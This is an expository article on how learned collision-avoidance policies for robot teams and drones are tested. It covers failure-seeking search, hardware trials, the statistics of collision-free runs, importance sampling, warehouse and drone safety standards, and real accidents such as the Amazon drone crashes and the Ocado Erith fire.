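Random starting positions produce many easy runs, since most robots meet few others on the way. A search can instead use the results of earlier runs, or the policy's own predictions, to look for starts that are likely to fail. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) uses disagreement between agents' predictions to choose which starts to test. Agents that share a reward should predict about the same future reward from the same starting state. The paper's method, DisQ, compares these predictions and runs the test only if they differ by more than a set threshold.

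In most of the settings tested across four benchmark environments, DisQ found more failures than random testing or a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the starting states that gave the worst results. A failure meant an unusually low reward, not necessarily a collision. DisQ works only for agents that learn to predict the value of each action, so it can't be applied directly to GCBF+. A similar search for Def-MARL could start with the positions where its network predicts the worst violation, but it would miss dangerous positions that the network wrongly predicts are safe.

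Research on self-driving cars shows more directly that ordinary tests can miss many collisions. In *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026), a guided search over driving manoeuvres produced collisions in 85% of episodes, while the default driving model without the search produced none. The search deliberately seeks out dangerous situations, so the 85% does not estimate how often cars would crash.

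Some of these failures occur only when more than one neighbour is badly placed. In *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), two other vehicles hemmed in the tested car and caused a collision or a near miss. A search for failures in robot teams should therefore be able to control several agents at once, especially since three robots can be unsafe together even when every pair is safe.

Searches can also find differences that the failure rate doesn't show. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), two driving controllers each failed in 51.43% of tests, but only one was hit about equally often at the front, side and rear. A third controller, which was partly learned, crashed much more violently, at an average relative speed of 19.7 m/s.

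A search may also produce collisions that no controller could have prevented. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at some moment shortly before it, the car had at least 5 m of free space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. By this measure, about 40% of the collisions found for a simulator's built-in driver were avoidable, compared with 84% for a learned controller in the same setup. Testers of robot teams could check for avoidable collisions in a similar way, by replaying each collision and having the robot brake or swerve earlier.

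The likelihood of a failure also matters. Adaptive stress testing, one of the methods described in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), searches for disturbances that cause a failure but are still probable under normal conditions. For a robot team, this would rank a plausible sensor error above a coordinated attack by five teammates.

### What a benchmark can include

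Many of these changes would be cheap to add to existing simulators. The levels below are suggestions.

| Change | A simple version |
|---|---|
| Partners | replace one agent, a quarter of the team and half of the team with agents that ignore others, stop or run ORCA |
| Bodies | mix sizes, top speeds and motion models, with one type left out of training |
| Sensing | add position and velocity errors at several levels, and hide some neighbours |
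| Timing | delay observations or commands by one, three and five steps |
| Messages | drop the same share of messages at random and in one long block |
| Layout | add long walls, doorways and dead ends that were absent from training |

Testing each change separately would show which one causes the damage. Combinations are harder to cover, since six changes with five levels each give 15,625 settings for every starting position. Searching these settings for failures is a better use of computing time than testing all of them.

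No benchmark can list every way a partner might behave. Other companies' robots run controllers that the tester has never seen, and a fault can change a robot's behaviour halfway through a run. People also respond to what the robots do, as Schaepper did when he fell behind, and replaying recorded human paths would miss those responses. If a benchmark publishes a fixed set of partners, developers can train against it until their policies are as closely fitted to those partners as the independently trained drones were to theirs. A benchmark could keep some partner controllers secret and replace them regularly, which would at least make the test partners unfamiliar.

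## What do tests on real robots show, and how many collision-free runs are enough?

Real robots face problems that a simulator can leave out, such as late radio messages, noisy position estimates and motors that don't respond exactly as commanded. Many published trials of learned collision avoidance on robot teams report no collisions, but these trials are small, typically with two to eight robots and a few dozen runs at most. In many of them, outside equipment did work that the robots would have to do themselves in actual use.

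### Swapping places with GCBF+

Zhang and colleagues tested GCBF+ on Crazyflies, small quadrotors that they had also simulated. The drones started on a circle, and each had to swap places with the drone opposite. Six drones did this 32 times without a collision. All the straight paths cross in the middle, so the drones have to avoid one another in every run, unlike many agents in simulated tests with random goals.

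The team then added large fixed obstacles, and all 8 runs with six drones succeeded. In another trial, a person moved an extra drone on a tripod as an obstacle, without the controller being given its path in advance. Finally, four drones took off from wheeled robots that were driving in a circle, and each landed on the robot opposite. The drones kept a safe distance in these last two trials, but the paper doesn't report the number of runs for either.

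A laptop ran the learned policy for all the drones 50 times per second. The team had trained the policy on the double-integrator model, so it output an acceleration. The laptop calculated where an ideal double integrator would be a twentieth of a second later and sent that target by radio. A conventional controller on each drone then set the motors to follow it. The trials therefore tested real flight, with imperfect tracking and a radio link. They show that a policy trained on a very simple motion model can steer real quadrotors.

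The drone flights did not test sensing. Base stations at the corners of the flight area provided the signals for locating the drones, and the laptop had every drone's position, so no drone had to detect another. The drones also carried no LiDAR, so the laptop used their positions to calculate what one would have measured. A real sensor can make errors, such as missing a pane of glass. The 8 obstacle runs therefore show that the policy reacts well to correct readings, but not that a drone could obtain them in flight.

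### Other trials with robot teams

Zhang and colleagues used similar equipment for Def-MARL. Three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals, without assigned goals. They succeeded from all 16 random starting positions by going through one at a time. Seven drones, all the team had, succeeded from 9 starting positions in the same space. In another 16 runs, two drones kept a moving third drone in view and stayed safe every time. The laptop simulated distributed control by giving each drone's policy only local information.

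These results are a little stronger than a count of crashes, because a drone counted as unsafe if it entered a safety radius larger than its body. The team also flew the drones through the corridor using two planning methods. When each drone planned for itself, 10 of 16 runs succeeded, and when a central planner was used with assigned goals, 14 did. If the runs are independent, two equally good methods would show a gap at least as large as the one between Def-MARL's 16 successes and the separate planners' 10 only about 2% of the time, but a gap at least as large as 16 to 14 about half the time. The trial is good evidence that Def-MARL is better than the separate planners, but not that it is better than the central one.

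Choi and colleagues tested their layered controller on three Crazyflie drones, which had to pass through two shared waypoints before landing. An external camera system located the drones, and one laptop ran a separate policy for each. The drones finished in 12.95 seconds using policies trained with the safety filter and 25.29 seconds using policies trained without it. The filter was on during flight in both cases. In the slower case, it kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were using, so that drone had to make a second pass. The trial illustrates a gain in efficiency but provides little evidence about safety, because the paper doesn't report the number of runs.

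Some newer trials relied less on outside equipment. In *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, four TurtleBot3 robots used their own LiDAR, estimated their positions from wheel and motion sensors, and reached their goals without a collision. However, they started from known positions, and this kind of estimate drifts as a robot drives, so a longer trial would be harder. The paper does not report the number of hardware runs. In simulation, the method had no collisions in 100 trials per setting, but its success rate fell from 88% with five robots to 68% with eight. Robots that had already arrived blocked the goal area, and the others ran out of time.

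*LEARN* (2025) put everything needed for avoidance on the drones. Six Crazyflies carried small depth sensors, estimated their own positions and ran the policy on a processor with less than a megabyte of memory. They detected obstacles themselves but shared their estimated positions by radio, so an error in one drone's estimate could also affect how its neighbours avoided it. The team flew them through six obstacle layouts, in a warehouse and outdoors, and reports "near zero" collision rates without giving a count. In simulation, with eight drones and 50 runs per task, every drone arrived safely in 88% of runs on a straight course, but in only 48% when the drones had to swap sides.

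| Trial | How robots were located | How they detected obstacles | Where the policy ran | Hardware runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBF+ | base stations | simulated LiDAR | one laptop | 32 without obstacles, 8 with |
| Def-MARL | base stations | known positions | one laptop | 16, 9 and 16 |
| Layered safety | external cameras | only other drones to avoid | one laptop | no number |
| Graph-based TurtleBots | own sensors, known starts | own LiDAR | not stated | no number |
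| LEARN | own sensors | own depth sensors | on each drone | six layouts, no number of runs |

None of the five trials provides a collision rate for a team that senses obstacles for itself. In the trials with a clear count, the robots were given information about the obstacles. The two trials with real obstacle sensing provide no count.

Papers on swarm methods sometimes test even less of the task. *SafeSwarm* (2025) presents a way for many drones to land safely, but its test on real hardware was five flights by one drone past three obstacles. *AttentionSwarm* (2025) reports collision-free flights with several Crazyflie drones, again located by external cameras. In *Learning Multi-Agent Local Collision-Avoidance for Collaborative Carrying tasks with Coupled Quadrupedal Robots* (2026), two four-legged robots avoided obstacles using only their own sensors, but a 2 m bar joined them, so they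 could not choose separate paths.

Tests of methods that don't use learning also commonly have few runs and rely on equipment outside the robots. *Passage-Focused Soft Coordination for Hierarchical Multi-Robot Navigation in Bottleneck Environments* (2026) tested a planner on eight wheeled robots, with external cameras and one desktop computer for all the calculations. All 17 runs succeeded without a collision.

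### What changes between the simulator and the robot

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) argues that the gap between simulation and reality is many gaps, one for each physical effect that the simulator gets wrong. Some arise only in teams of robots. According to *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026), real robots finish their actions at different times, so the same commands from the same starting positions can lead to different outcomes. The GCBF+ trials avoided part of this problem because a single program computed all the commands.

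Delay is another of these gaps. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) measured the delay on the hardware of its five-drone swarm and built it into the simulator. Information about obstacles was 0.1 seconds old and information about neighbours 0.2 seconds old. In 0.2 seconds, two drones closing at 2 m/s get 0.4 m closer, the width of one of these drones. A planner steered the lead drone, and the other four followed it using a learned policy and no radio contact. The swarm later flew indoors and outdoors. In simulated forests not seen in training, the whole swarm arrived safely in 97% of runs in a simplified forest and 72% in a more realistic one.

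More frequent commands don't always keep robots farther apart. In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026), the smallest distance between two real robots shrank as the command rate rose. It grew again at 120 commands per second, but the robots then delivered fewer parts. A simulator that runs at one fixed rate would not show this effect.

Single-robot studies suggest how large the gap between simulation and reality might be. In *NavRL++* (2026), adding simulated sensor failures, delays and similar faults cut success by over 10%, and by over 15% among dense obstacles. In *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026), industrial robots ran the same scenarios in a digital copy of a building and in the building itself. Training in the digital copy, with data altered to resemble reality, raised real-world success from 65.3% to 91.7%. These figures measure how often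 robots reached their goals, not how often they collided, and a team's success rate could fall by more or less than a single robot's.

A protective layer on the robots can hide a policy's mistakes, as collision shielding does in a simulator. In the swarm trials of *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), a robot that detected a possible collision ignored its policy and turned on the spot until the way was clear. A count of these interventions would be better evidence about the policy than the absence of crashes.

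Researchers can also run tests with the robot's safety shield switched off. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports no collisions in 18 real episodes with one shielded robot. Without the shield, the robot collided in 27.8% of episodes, although it reached the goal equally often. Those collisions show that the course was dangerous enough to test the shield, which the collision-free episodes alone could not show.

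### What zero collisions in n runs proves

Suppose every run has the same probability p of a collision and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no collisions in the 32 GCBF+ swaps, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a collision per swap is 9%. For the 8 swaps with obstacles, it is 31%. If the true probability were higher than the bound, fewer than one in twenty tests with the same number of swaps would be collision-free.

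A simple approximation follows by taking logarithms. The equation becomes n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

According to the statistical rule of three, a tester needs about 300,000 collision-free runs to show with 95% confidence that collisions happen in at most 1 run in 100,000. At one minute per run, that would take about 208 days of continuous testing.

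| Clean runs | Example | 95% upper bound on collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | GCBF+ drones with fixed obstacles | 31% |
| 9 | Def-MARL, seven drones | 28% |
| 16 | Def-MARL, three drones in the corridor | 17% |
| 32 | GCBF+ drones without obstacles | 9% |
| 100 | graph-based method, one simulated setting | 3% |
| 300 | | 1% |
| 300,000 | | 0.001% |

The actual collision rate may be much lower than the bound. But even a poor controller can pass a short test. A controller that collides in 2% of runs has a 52% chance of completing 32 runs without a collision, and one that collides in 10% of runs has a 43% chance of completing 8 runs without one.

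A long test is still useful after a single collision, but the upper bound on the collision rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs. The tester would then need about 474,000 runs in total to support the same claim of at most 1 collision in 100,000 runs.

For robots that operate continuously, we can count hours instead of runs. *SwarmNxt* (2026) describes four drones that flew among fixed obstacles using onboard depth sensing and a conventional planner. They had no collisions in 30 minutes of total flight time. If collisions occur at a constant rate, the upper bound is 3 divided by half an hour, or 6 collisions per hour.

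Papers use different conventions for these bounds. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, while the formula above gives 86.1%, because the paper uses a two-sided interval, which reserves 2.5% for each end. Either convention is fine if the paper names it. *Training-Free Diffusion Planning with Analytical Local Scores* (2026), which presents a planner for robot teams, helpfully includes an appendix table that gives a lower limit of 98.5% next to each perfect score.

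### Which runs count as separate evidence

The 9% bound uses n = 32 runs rather than the 192 individual flights (six drones per run), because drones in the same run do not succeed or fail independently. One collision can spoil two flights, and a fault in the laptop or the base stations could affect all six. Using n = 192 would wrongly lower the bound to 1.5%.

The simulation results in *LEARN* show how large this effect can be. When eight drones swapped sides, 84.3% of them arrived safely. If they had failed independently, all eight would have succeeded in 0.843⁸, or about 25%, of runs. They actually did so in 48%, so the failures were concentrated in fewer runs. Time steps are even less independent than drones, since a drone that is safe now will very probably be safe a fiftieth of a second later.

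Runs can also be too similar. The 32 GCBF+ swaps all used a circular arrangement. Suppose that 10% of possible layouts always cause a collision and the rest never do. A tester who picks one layout at random and repeats it 32 times has a 90% chance of seeing no collisions, and 32,000 repeats would not change that. If the tester picks a new layout at random for each of the 32 runs, the chance drops to 3%.

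*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. With K layouts and J runs on each, the variance of the average success rate is

(σ² + B/J) / K,

where σ² is the variance in difficulty between layouts and B is the random variation between runs on the same layout. More repeats reduce only the second term, while more layouts reduce both. If the collision rate averages 10% and varies between layouts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 32 runs on one layout give a standard error of about 11 points. One run on each of 32 layouts gives about 5. Repeats are still useful for finding out whether a particular failure happens every time.

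A bound from one trained policy applies only to that policy, because policies trained with different random seeds can behave very differently. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) also distinguishes uncertainty from a limited number of trials from variation between training seeds. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), four versions of one robot-arm policy that differed only in their training seed failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 attempts.

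An operator who installs one policy and never changes it needs many runs with that policy, but a researcher who claims that a training method produces safe policies also needs to test many trained policies. Even if three out of three policies were perfectly safe, the upper bound on the share of the method's policies that are unsafe would be 63%.

Changing the controller also restarts the count of collision-free runs. Suppose a team tests a new version of its controller in 8 runs, discards it if there is a collision, and tries up to five versions. If every version collides in 10% of runs, there is a 94% chance that one of them completes its 8 runs without a collision. Reporting only those 8 runs would be misleading. Testing the chosen version in new runs avoids this problem.

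The bound applies only to the conditions tested, no matter how many collision-free runs there are. The GCBF+ figure of 9% applies to six drones swapping places in that room, with working base stations and every drone running the same policy. It does not bound the collision rate in wind, in a larger team or with a camera instead of simulated LiDAR. If a test mixes several conditions, the bound applies to that mixture, so a condition that is rare in the test but common in use can still be dangerous.

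### Estimating rare collisions in simulation

Even in simulation, 300,000 runs can be slow, and a rarer failure may require many millions. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous disturbances more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. If P(x) is the normal probability of the disturbances x in a run and Q(x) is their probability in the altered simulator, each run gets the weight P(x)/Q(x). The estimated collision probability is the sum of the weights of the runs with a collision, divided by the total number of runs.

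For example, suppose two robots approach a crossing, and each brakes late with probability 0.001, independently of the other. They collide only if both brake late, so ordinary simulation would produce one collision per million runs on average. The tester instead raises the probability of late braking to 0.5 for each robot.

| Who brakes late | Share of altered runs | Weight of each run |
|---|---|---|
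| both robots | 25% | 0.000004 |
| one robot | 50% | 0.004 |
| neither robot | 25% | 4 |

In 1,000 altered runs, about 250 end in a collision. The estimated collision probability is 250 × 0.000004 / 1,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 5% of that value. Ordinary simulation would need over 300 million runs to be as precise.

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of this approach. A single collision between two robots that both braked normally would add 4/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 1 in 250. The tester also has only about 250 runs with normal braking, and by the rule of three, 250 collision-free runs are still consistent with a collision rate as high as 1.2%. Making one danger more common leaves fewer runs for finding others, so a tester should keep a large share of ordinary runs or use several altered simulators.

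The tester also has to know which disturbances to make more common. Adaptive stress testing can help find them by searching for the most likely failures. The search algorithm chooses disturbances at each step. It is rewarded for causing a collision and penalized for each unlikely disturbance, usually based on the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. If the robots in the example could also collide after one large position error, with a probability of 1 in 50,000, that failure would be 20 times as likely as two late brakings, and a successful search would report it first.

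A search for likely failures finds an example of a failure, and the probability of that example is only a lower bound on the total probability of a collision, because thousands of slightly different sequences may also lead to one. It is sensible to run this search first, then make the disturbances it finds more common and use importance sampling to estimate how often they cause collisions.

### When the simulator is wrong

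Importance sampling can give a precise but wrong collision rate if the simulator is inaccurate. If real robots brake late once in 100 approaches instead of once in 1,000, the true collision rate in the example is 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the estimate. The error is larger still if a single radio fault delays both robots and accounts for all the late braking. The robots then always brake late together, so even if each brakes late only once in 1,000 approaches, the collision rate is 1 in 1,000. The standard error of 5% would not reflect either mistake.

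Real runs are often more useful for checking the simulator than for counting collisions. A 20-second flight with 50 position updates per second gives 1,000 measurements of delay, which can show how often updates arrive late and whether they arrive late for several drones at once. These measurements are not independent, so the tester still needs many flights on different days.

Testers can also compare whole runs in simulation and on real robots, though a simulator that is accurate for one robot may be badly wrong for another. *RESET* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, recreated the layout of each real trial in simulation and ran the same program. The outcomes matched in 95% of 80 trials on one robot and in 90% of trials on another. But a humanoid robot succeeded in only 33% of its real trials, compared with 84% in simulation, because its body shifted whenever it moved its arms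 and the program did not correct for this.

Even 95% agreement means 4 mismatches in 80 trials, far too many to support a claim about 1 run in 100,000. For collision avoidance, comparing distances would reveal more than comparing outcomes. The GCBF+ team recorded the smallest distance between drones across its 32 swaps. Simulating the same swaps and comparing the two sets of distances would show whether the real drones came closer to each other than in simulation, even though none collided.

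## What does deployment demand that the test leaves out?

In the test, the learned policy is often the only thing that keeps a robot from hitting something. In a commercial warehouse or drone delivery service, central software plans the traffic, separate safety equipment stops a robot that gets too close to a person, and staff check for new obstacles. In the two best-documented warehouse projects that use learning, the learned software manages traffic while conventional software handles collision avoidance.

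### How warehouses keep robots apart

A warehouse traffic system typically divides the floor into locations, and a robot must reserve a location before entering it. If another robot holds the reservation, the first one waits. Robots that obey the system can't collide, and none has to predict how far another will swerve. The system also tracks every robot's position and destination, information that an agent in the test doesn't have.

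Reservations work only if robots stop where they should. A robot with worn brakes can slide into the next location, and a person can step into a reserved location. Driverless trucks that work near people therefore also have a laser scanner that monitors a zone around the truck and a safety circuit that applies the brakes if anything enters it. The circuit doesn't depend on the navigation software, so it still works if a faulty policy commands full speed.

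ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires the function that detects people to reach performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A failure is dangerous if the function would not work when someone needed it. A fleet of 1,000 trucks running nonstop accumulates 8.8 million hours a year, so at that limit it could have about nine such failures a year. Each would lead to an injury only if someone got in the way before staff found the fault. A collision score from a simulator can't replace this failure rate, because the simulated sensors and brakes never fail.

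Robots also slow down near people. ISO 10218:2025, a standard mainly for robot arms, includes a method called speed and separation monitoring, which keeps a robot far enough from a person to stop before they touch. Without the allowances for measurement error and for a person's reach, the required distance is

S = v_p(t + v_r/a) + v_r·t + v_r²/2a.

Here v_p is the person's speed toward the robot, v_r is the robot's speed, t is the robot's reaction time and a is its braking deceleration. The first term is how far the person walks before the robot stops, and the other two add up to how far the robot travels. The table uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a braking deceleration of 2 m/s².

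| Robot's speed | Person covers | Robot covers | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.08 m | 0.64 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.45 m | 1.57 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.92 m | 1.40 m | 3.32 m |

The person covers more than half of the distance in every row. The formula is for a person who keeps walking toward the robot, but a policy trained only with cooperative agents would rely on the person to help avoid a collision. Whether this matters depends on the site. Robots on a closed floor meet people only when staff go in, while Amazon says its Proteus robots move heavy carts through open areas among employees.

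### Where warehouses use learning

Amazon, which announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, uses a family of neural networks called DeepFleet. Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four models, trained on millions of hours of robot movements, that predict where the robots on a floor will go next. The researchers tested 60-second forecasts on seven floors, using days held out of training. The most accurate model overall estimated the share of time that robots lose to congestion with an error of 3.4%. Its predicted paths were off by an average of 8.7 m, even after the researchers aligned their timing with that of the real paths. Position errors of that size may be acceptable for predicting congestion, but they are far too large for steering two robots past each other.

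The models also don't have to avoid collisions. When the most accurate one runs a forecast, each simulated robot tries to reserve the locations it wants to enter and waits if another robot has them, so the robots stay apart even when the network predicts a bad move.

According to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, DeepFleet already helps assign tasks and route robots around likely congestion, and it has made the fleet 10% more efficient. Amazon's announcement compares it to a city's traffic management system. Neither account describes it as steering or braking individual robots, and the 10% figure does not measure safety.

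The other project is behind reports in 2026 that a learned system raised warehouse throughput by 25%. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, studied simulated robots that get a new task whenever they finish one. The team came from MIT and Symbotic, a warehouse automation company that also funded the research. Their system works in three steps:

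1. A neural network looks at each robot's shortest path to its upcoming goals and proposes an order of priority. With 120 robots, the number of possible orders has 199 digits, so trying them all is impossible.
2. A conventional planner finds a path for the first robot, then finds one for the second that avoids the first, and so on down the list. It plans 20 steps ahead and starts again every 5 steps.
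3. If some robots have no free path, a repair procedure makes robots wait so that no two collide.

On the layout modelled on a Symbotic warehouse, with 120 robots, the order chosen from the network's proposals left at least one robot without a free path, and so needed repair, in 97% of planning rounds. With random proposals, the figure was 99%. The repair procedure guarantees that robots don't collide within the planned steps, but not that they make progress. If several robots stand in a loop and each needs to move into the next one's place, they can all wait indefinitely.

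The 25% is an average gain over random priority orders, across two layouts, three team sizes and two settings for the number of orders tried. The gain ranged from 3% to 80% and was usually larger with more robots. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* also describes this as a comparison with traditional algorithms, but the lead over the best of those was smaller. The learned system completed 7% to 13% more tasks than WPPL, a conventional planner that won a 2023 competition. With 80 robots on the Symbotic layout, another conventional planner completed 13% more tasks than the learned system. When each method used its own best team size and planning window, the learned system led the best alternative by 6% on one layout and 4% on the other.

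Han Zheng, the lead author, told MIT News that even a 2% or 3% gain would matter in a giant warehouse, but the same article calls the system "still far away from real-world deployment". The robots in the study move in step on a grid and always carry out their commands.

In both projects, a bad output from the network wastes time, because other software still keeps the robots apart. A bad output from a policy trained for the collision-avoidance test is riskier, because it directly controls how a robot moves.

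### How drones stay apart

Drone operators can reserve airspace much as warehouse robots reserve floor space. An operator describes a planned route as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. If two drones need the same block at overlapping times, one leaves later or takes another route. This works only among operators who share their plans, and the pilot of a small private plane may not take part.

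Detect-and-avoid systems help drones avoid aircraft that are missing from the plan. A radio receiver, radar or camera finds the other aircraft, and software predicts whether it and the drone will come too close. If so, the drone or its remote pilot changes course. A learned avoidance policy would handle only the change of course, so it couldn't help if the sensors missed the other aircraft.

Drones also need a plan for when something goes wrong. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone cruises at up to 73 mph and switches to vertical flight to land. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, it can make a "safe contingent landing" when it meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, or after several systems fail, by scanning the ground for a clear spot and landing there. Amazon tests how the drone responds to component failures by using software to stop a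 motor or disable the main flight computer in flight. These tests can be dangerous. In September 2024, two of the company's drones collided during tests with a stopped engine.

### The risk ratio

ASTM F3442, a standard for detect-and-avoid systems on smaller drones, measures how much a system reduces the risk from crewed aircraft. Its main measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system / probability without it,

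where both probabilities come from the same set of encounters. A near mid-air collision means that the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that it makes things worse.

Suppose a tester simulates 10,000 encounters between a drone and a small plane, and 500 end in a near collision without the avoidance system but only 100 with it. Of those 100, 80 are among the original 500 that the system fails to prevent, and its own manoeuvres cause the other 20. The risk ratio is 100/500 = 0.2. If we score the same runs the way robot researchers do, the safety rate is 99%.

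The next table shows why the two measures can disagree. Each row has 10,000 encounters, but the tester has chosen them differently.

| Type of encounter | Near collisions without the system | Near collisions with it | Safety rate | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly distant passes | 100 | 90 | 99.1% | 0.9 |
| mixed | 500 | 100 | 99.0% | 0.2 |
| mostly collision courses | 5,000 | 500 | 95.0% | 0.1 |

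The safety rate is highest in the first row, where the system does almost nothing. The sparse Crazyflie test of GCBF had the same problem.

Researchers could report a similar ratio for robot teams by also running the nominal controller alone. In Guo and colleagues' LidarSpread results, the protective layer cut the share of unsafe agents from 68% to 2%, a ratio of about 0.03. This ratio describes the layer's contribution better than the safety rate does.

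The risk of a near collision depends partly on how often a drone meets other aircraft, which a risk ratio doesn't measure. To estimate near collisions per flight hour, we multiply the number of encounters per hour by the probability of a near collision without the system and then by the risk ratio. With one encounter per 1,000 hours and the mixed encounters in the table, this is 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.2, or one near collision per 100,000 hours. In airspace with ten times as many encounters of the same kind, the risk would be ten times as high with the same risk ratio. The ratio also counts only other aircraft, so a drone with an excellent score could still hit a static obstacle such as a crane.

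### Would the test have caught these accidents?

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, according to a US National Transportation Safety Board account reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area from rooftops twice a day, and they found no obstructions at 6:58 that morning. Workers put the crane up between 7:30 and 8:00. The next scan would normally have been around midday, but at 9:49 a drone on a route planned at about 200 feet flew into the boom.

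A crane is a static obstacle, a kind of hazard that the test includes, but an agent in the test receives accurate LiDAR points as soon as an obstacle comes into range. The NTSB account doesn't establish whether the drone detected the crane. If it didn't, the ability to avoid every detected obstacle would not have prevented the collision. Late detection could also have caused it, because at 73 mph, a drone that can brake at 5 m/s² needs more than 100 m to stop. The formal version of the task rules out late detection by assumption.

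The second drone hit the crane at about 9:58, according to NTSB Reports (2025). The first took 99 seconds to fly from the delivery centre to the crane. If the second took the same route at a similar speed, it set off about seven minutes after the first crash. A rule that grounds the fleet when a drone unexpectedly stops sending data might have prevented the second collision. The usual test can't show that such a rule is missing, because its agents all start together and none has to learn from another's crash.

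Two earlier crashes had a different cause. In December 2024, an MK30 on a test flight in Oregon shut off its propellers 217 feet above the ground and fell. Another did the same four minutes later at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), faulty LiDAR readings led the software to treat the drones as on the ground. The article says rain caused the faulty readings after a software update, but FLYING reports that the NTSB found no rain in the area. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the probable cause, which was a wrong altitude indication from the update.

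The test would almost certainly have missed this fault, because the simulator gives each agent its true position. It might not even have recorded the crashes, since the usual scores count collisions with other agents and obstacles but not with the ground. Both drones ran the same faulty software, so flying more of them would probably have caused more crashes.

In the third case, three robots collided with one another at a warehouse in Erith, London, that belonged to the online supermarket Ocado, and a fire broke out on 16 July 2021 (Bateman, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*, 2021). The early accounts do not explain why the robots collided, so we can't say whether the test would have helped, although this looks like the accident it should catch. The traffic software might have sent two robots to the same place, or a robot might have failed to brake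 or reported the wrong position. The test as researchers usually run it could expose only faults in the robots' decisions.

Testers could add some of these causes to a simulator fairly easily.

| Accident | Possible addition to the test |
|---|---|
| Drones and crane | add an obstacle after the route is set, and make the sensors miss it in some runs |
| Second drone at the same crane | start agents at intervals, and check whether later ones avoid the site of a crash |
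| False altitude reading | give every agent the same wrong reading at some point in the run |
| Warehouse robots | make one robot overshoot its stopping point or report an old position |

It is easier to choose which faults to add to the test after an accident than before one. A simulator always includes fewer faults than a real fleet can have, so operators also need safeguards that work when the cause of a failure is unknown, such as an independent stop or a rule that grounds the fleet.

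### What happens after contact

Only three robots collided at Ocado's Erith warehouse. In a fleet of 1,000, a three-robot collision would leave the per-agent safety rate at 99.7%. But about 100 firefighters attended the resulting fire, which took more than 13 hours to bring under control, according to London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021). About 800 staff evacuated, and nobody reported an injury. Logistics Manager's *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse* reports that Ocado cancelled thousands of orders.

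The Erith fire damaged less than 1% of the grid on which the robots run, whereas an electrical fault in 2019 led to the loss of Ocado's entire Andover warehouse. CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* quotes the company crediting fire protection measures, many of them added after a safety review in 2019. These measures probably saved the Erith building, though they did not prevent the collision.

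Contact can also end without injury. In November 2025, an MK30 drone clipped an internet cable as it took off from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas. The contact damaged its propellers, but the drone made a safe contingency landing and hurt nobody. In the test, it would count as one colliding agent, the same as a drone that fell onto a street.

Weight matters as much as the ability to recover. Amazon's Hercules robot can carry 1,250 pounds (567 kg). That load alone has about 19,000 times the kinetic energy of a 30-gram Crazyflie when both move at 1 m/s. The same collision rate may therefore be tolerable on the test drone and unacceptable on a warehouse robot.

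In most versions of the test, a collision has no lasting effect on the other robots. In a warehouse, staff may have to stop the other robots before they can reach the damaged ones. According to MIT News, congestion or a collision can force a company to shut down a whole warehouse for hours.

Downtime after collisions can make a seemingly excellent score too low for commercial use. Suppose that 1,000 robots complete 99.7% of two-minute runs without a collision. About one run in 300 then has a collision, or about one every ten hours of operation. If each collision closes the floor for two hours, the warehouse is shut for about a sixth of the time. An operator would want to know how long the fleet takes to return to normal, as well as how often robots collide.

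### The case for a narrow test

Defenders of the test can reply that it was never meant to cover a whole warehouse or delivery service. Engineers test brakes, sensors and software separately because a fault is easier to find in one part than in a complete system. In the Erith fire, for example, we can't tell from the collision alone which part failed. In the simulator, the sensors and motors work as specified, so when a robot hits a pillar it has detected in time, the fault is very likely in the policy.

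A policy that hits pillars even with perfect position data is unlikely to do better with noisy data and delayed commands. An independent emergency stop wouldn't make the policy acceptable, because a robot that keeps braking blocks traffic and delivers little.

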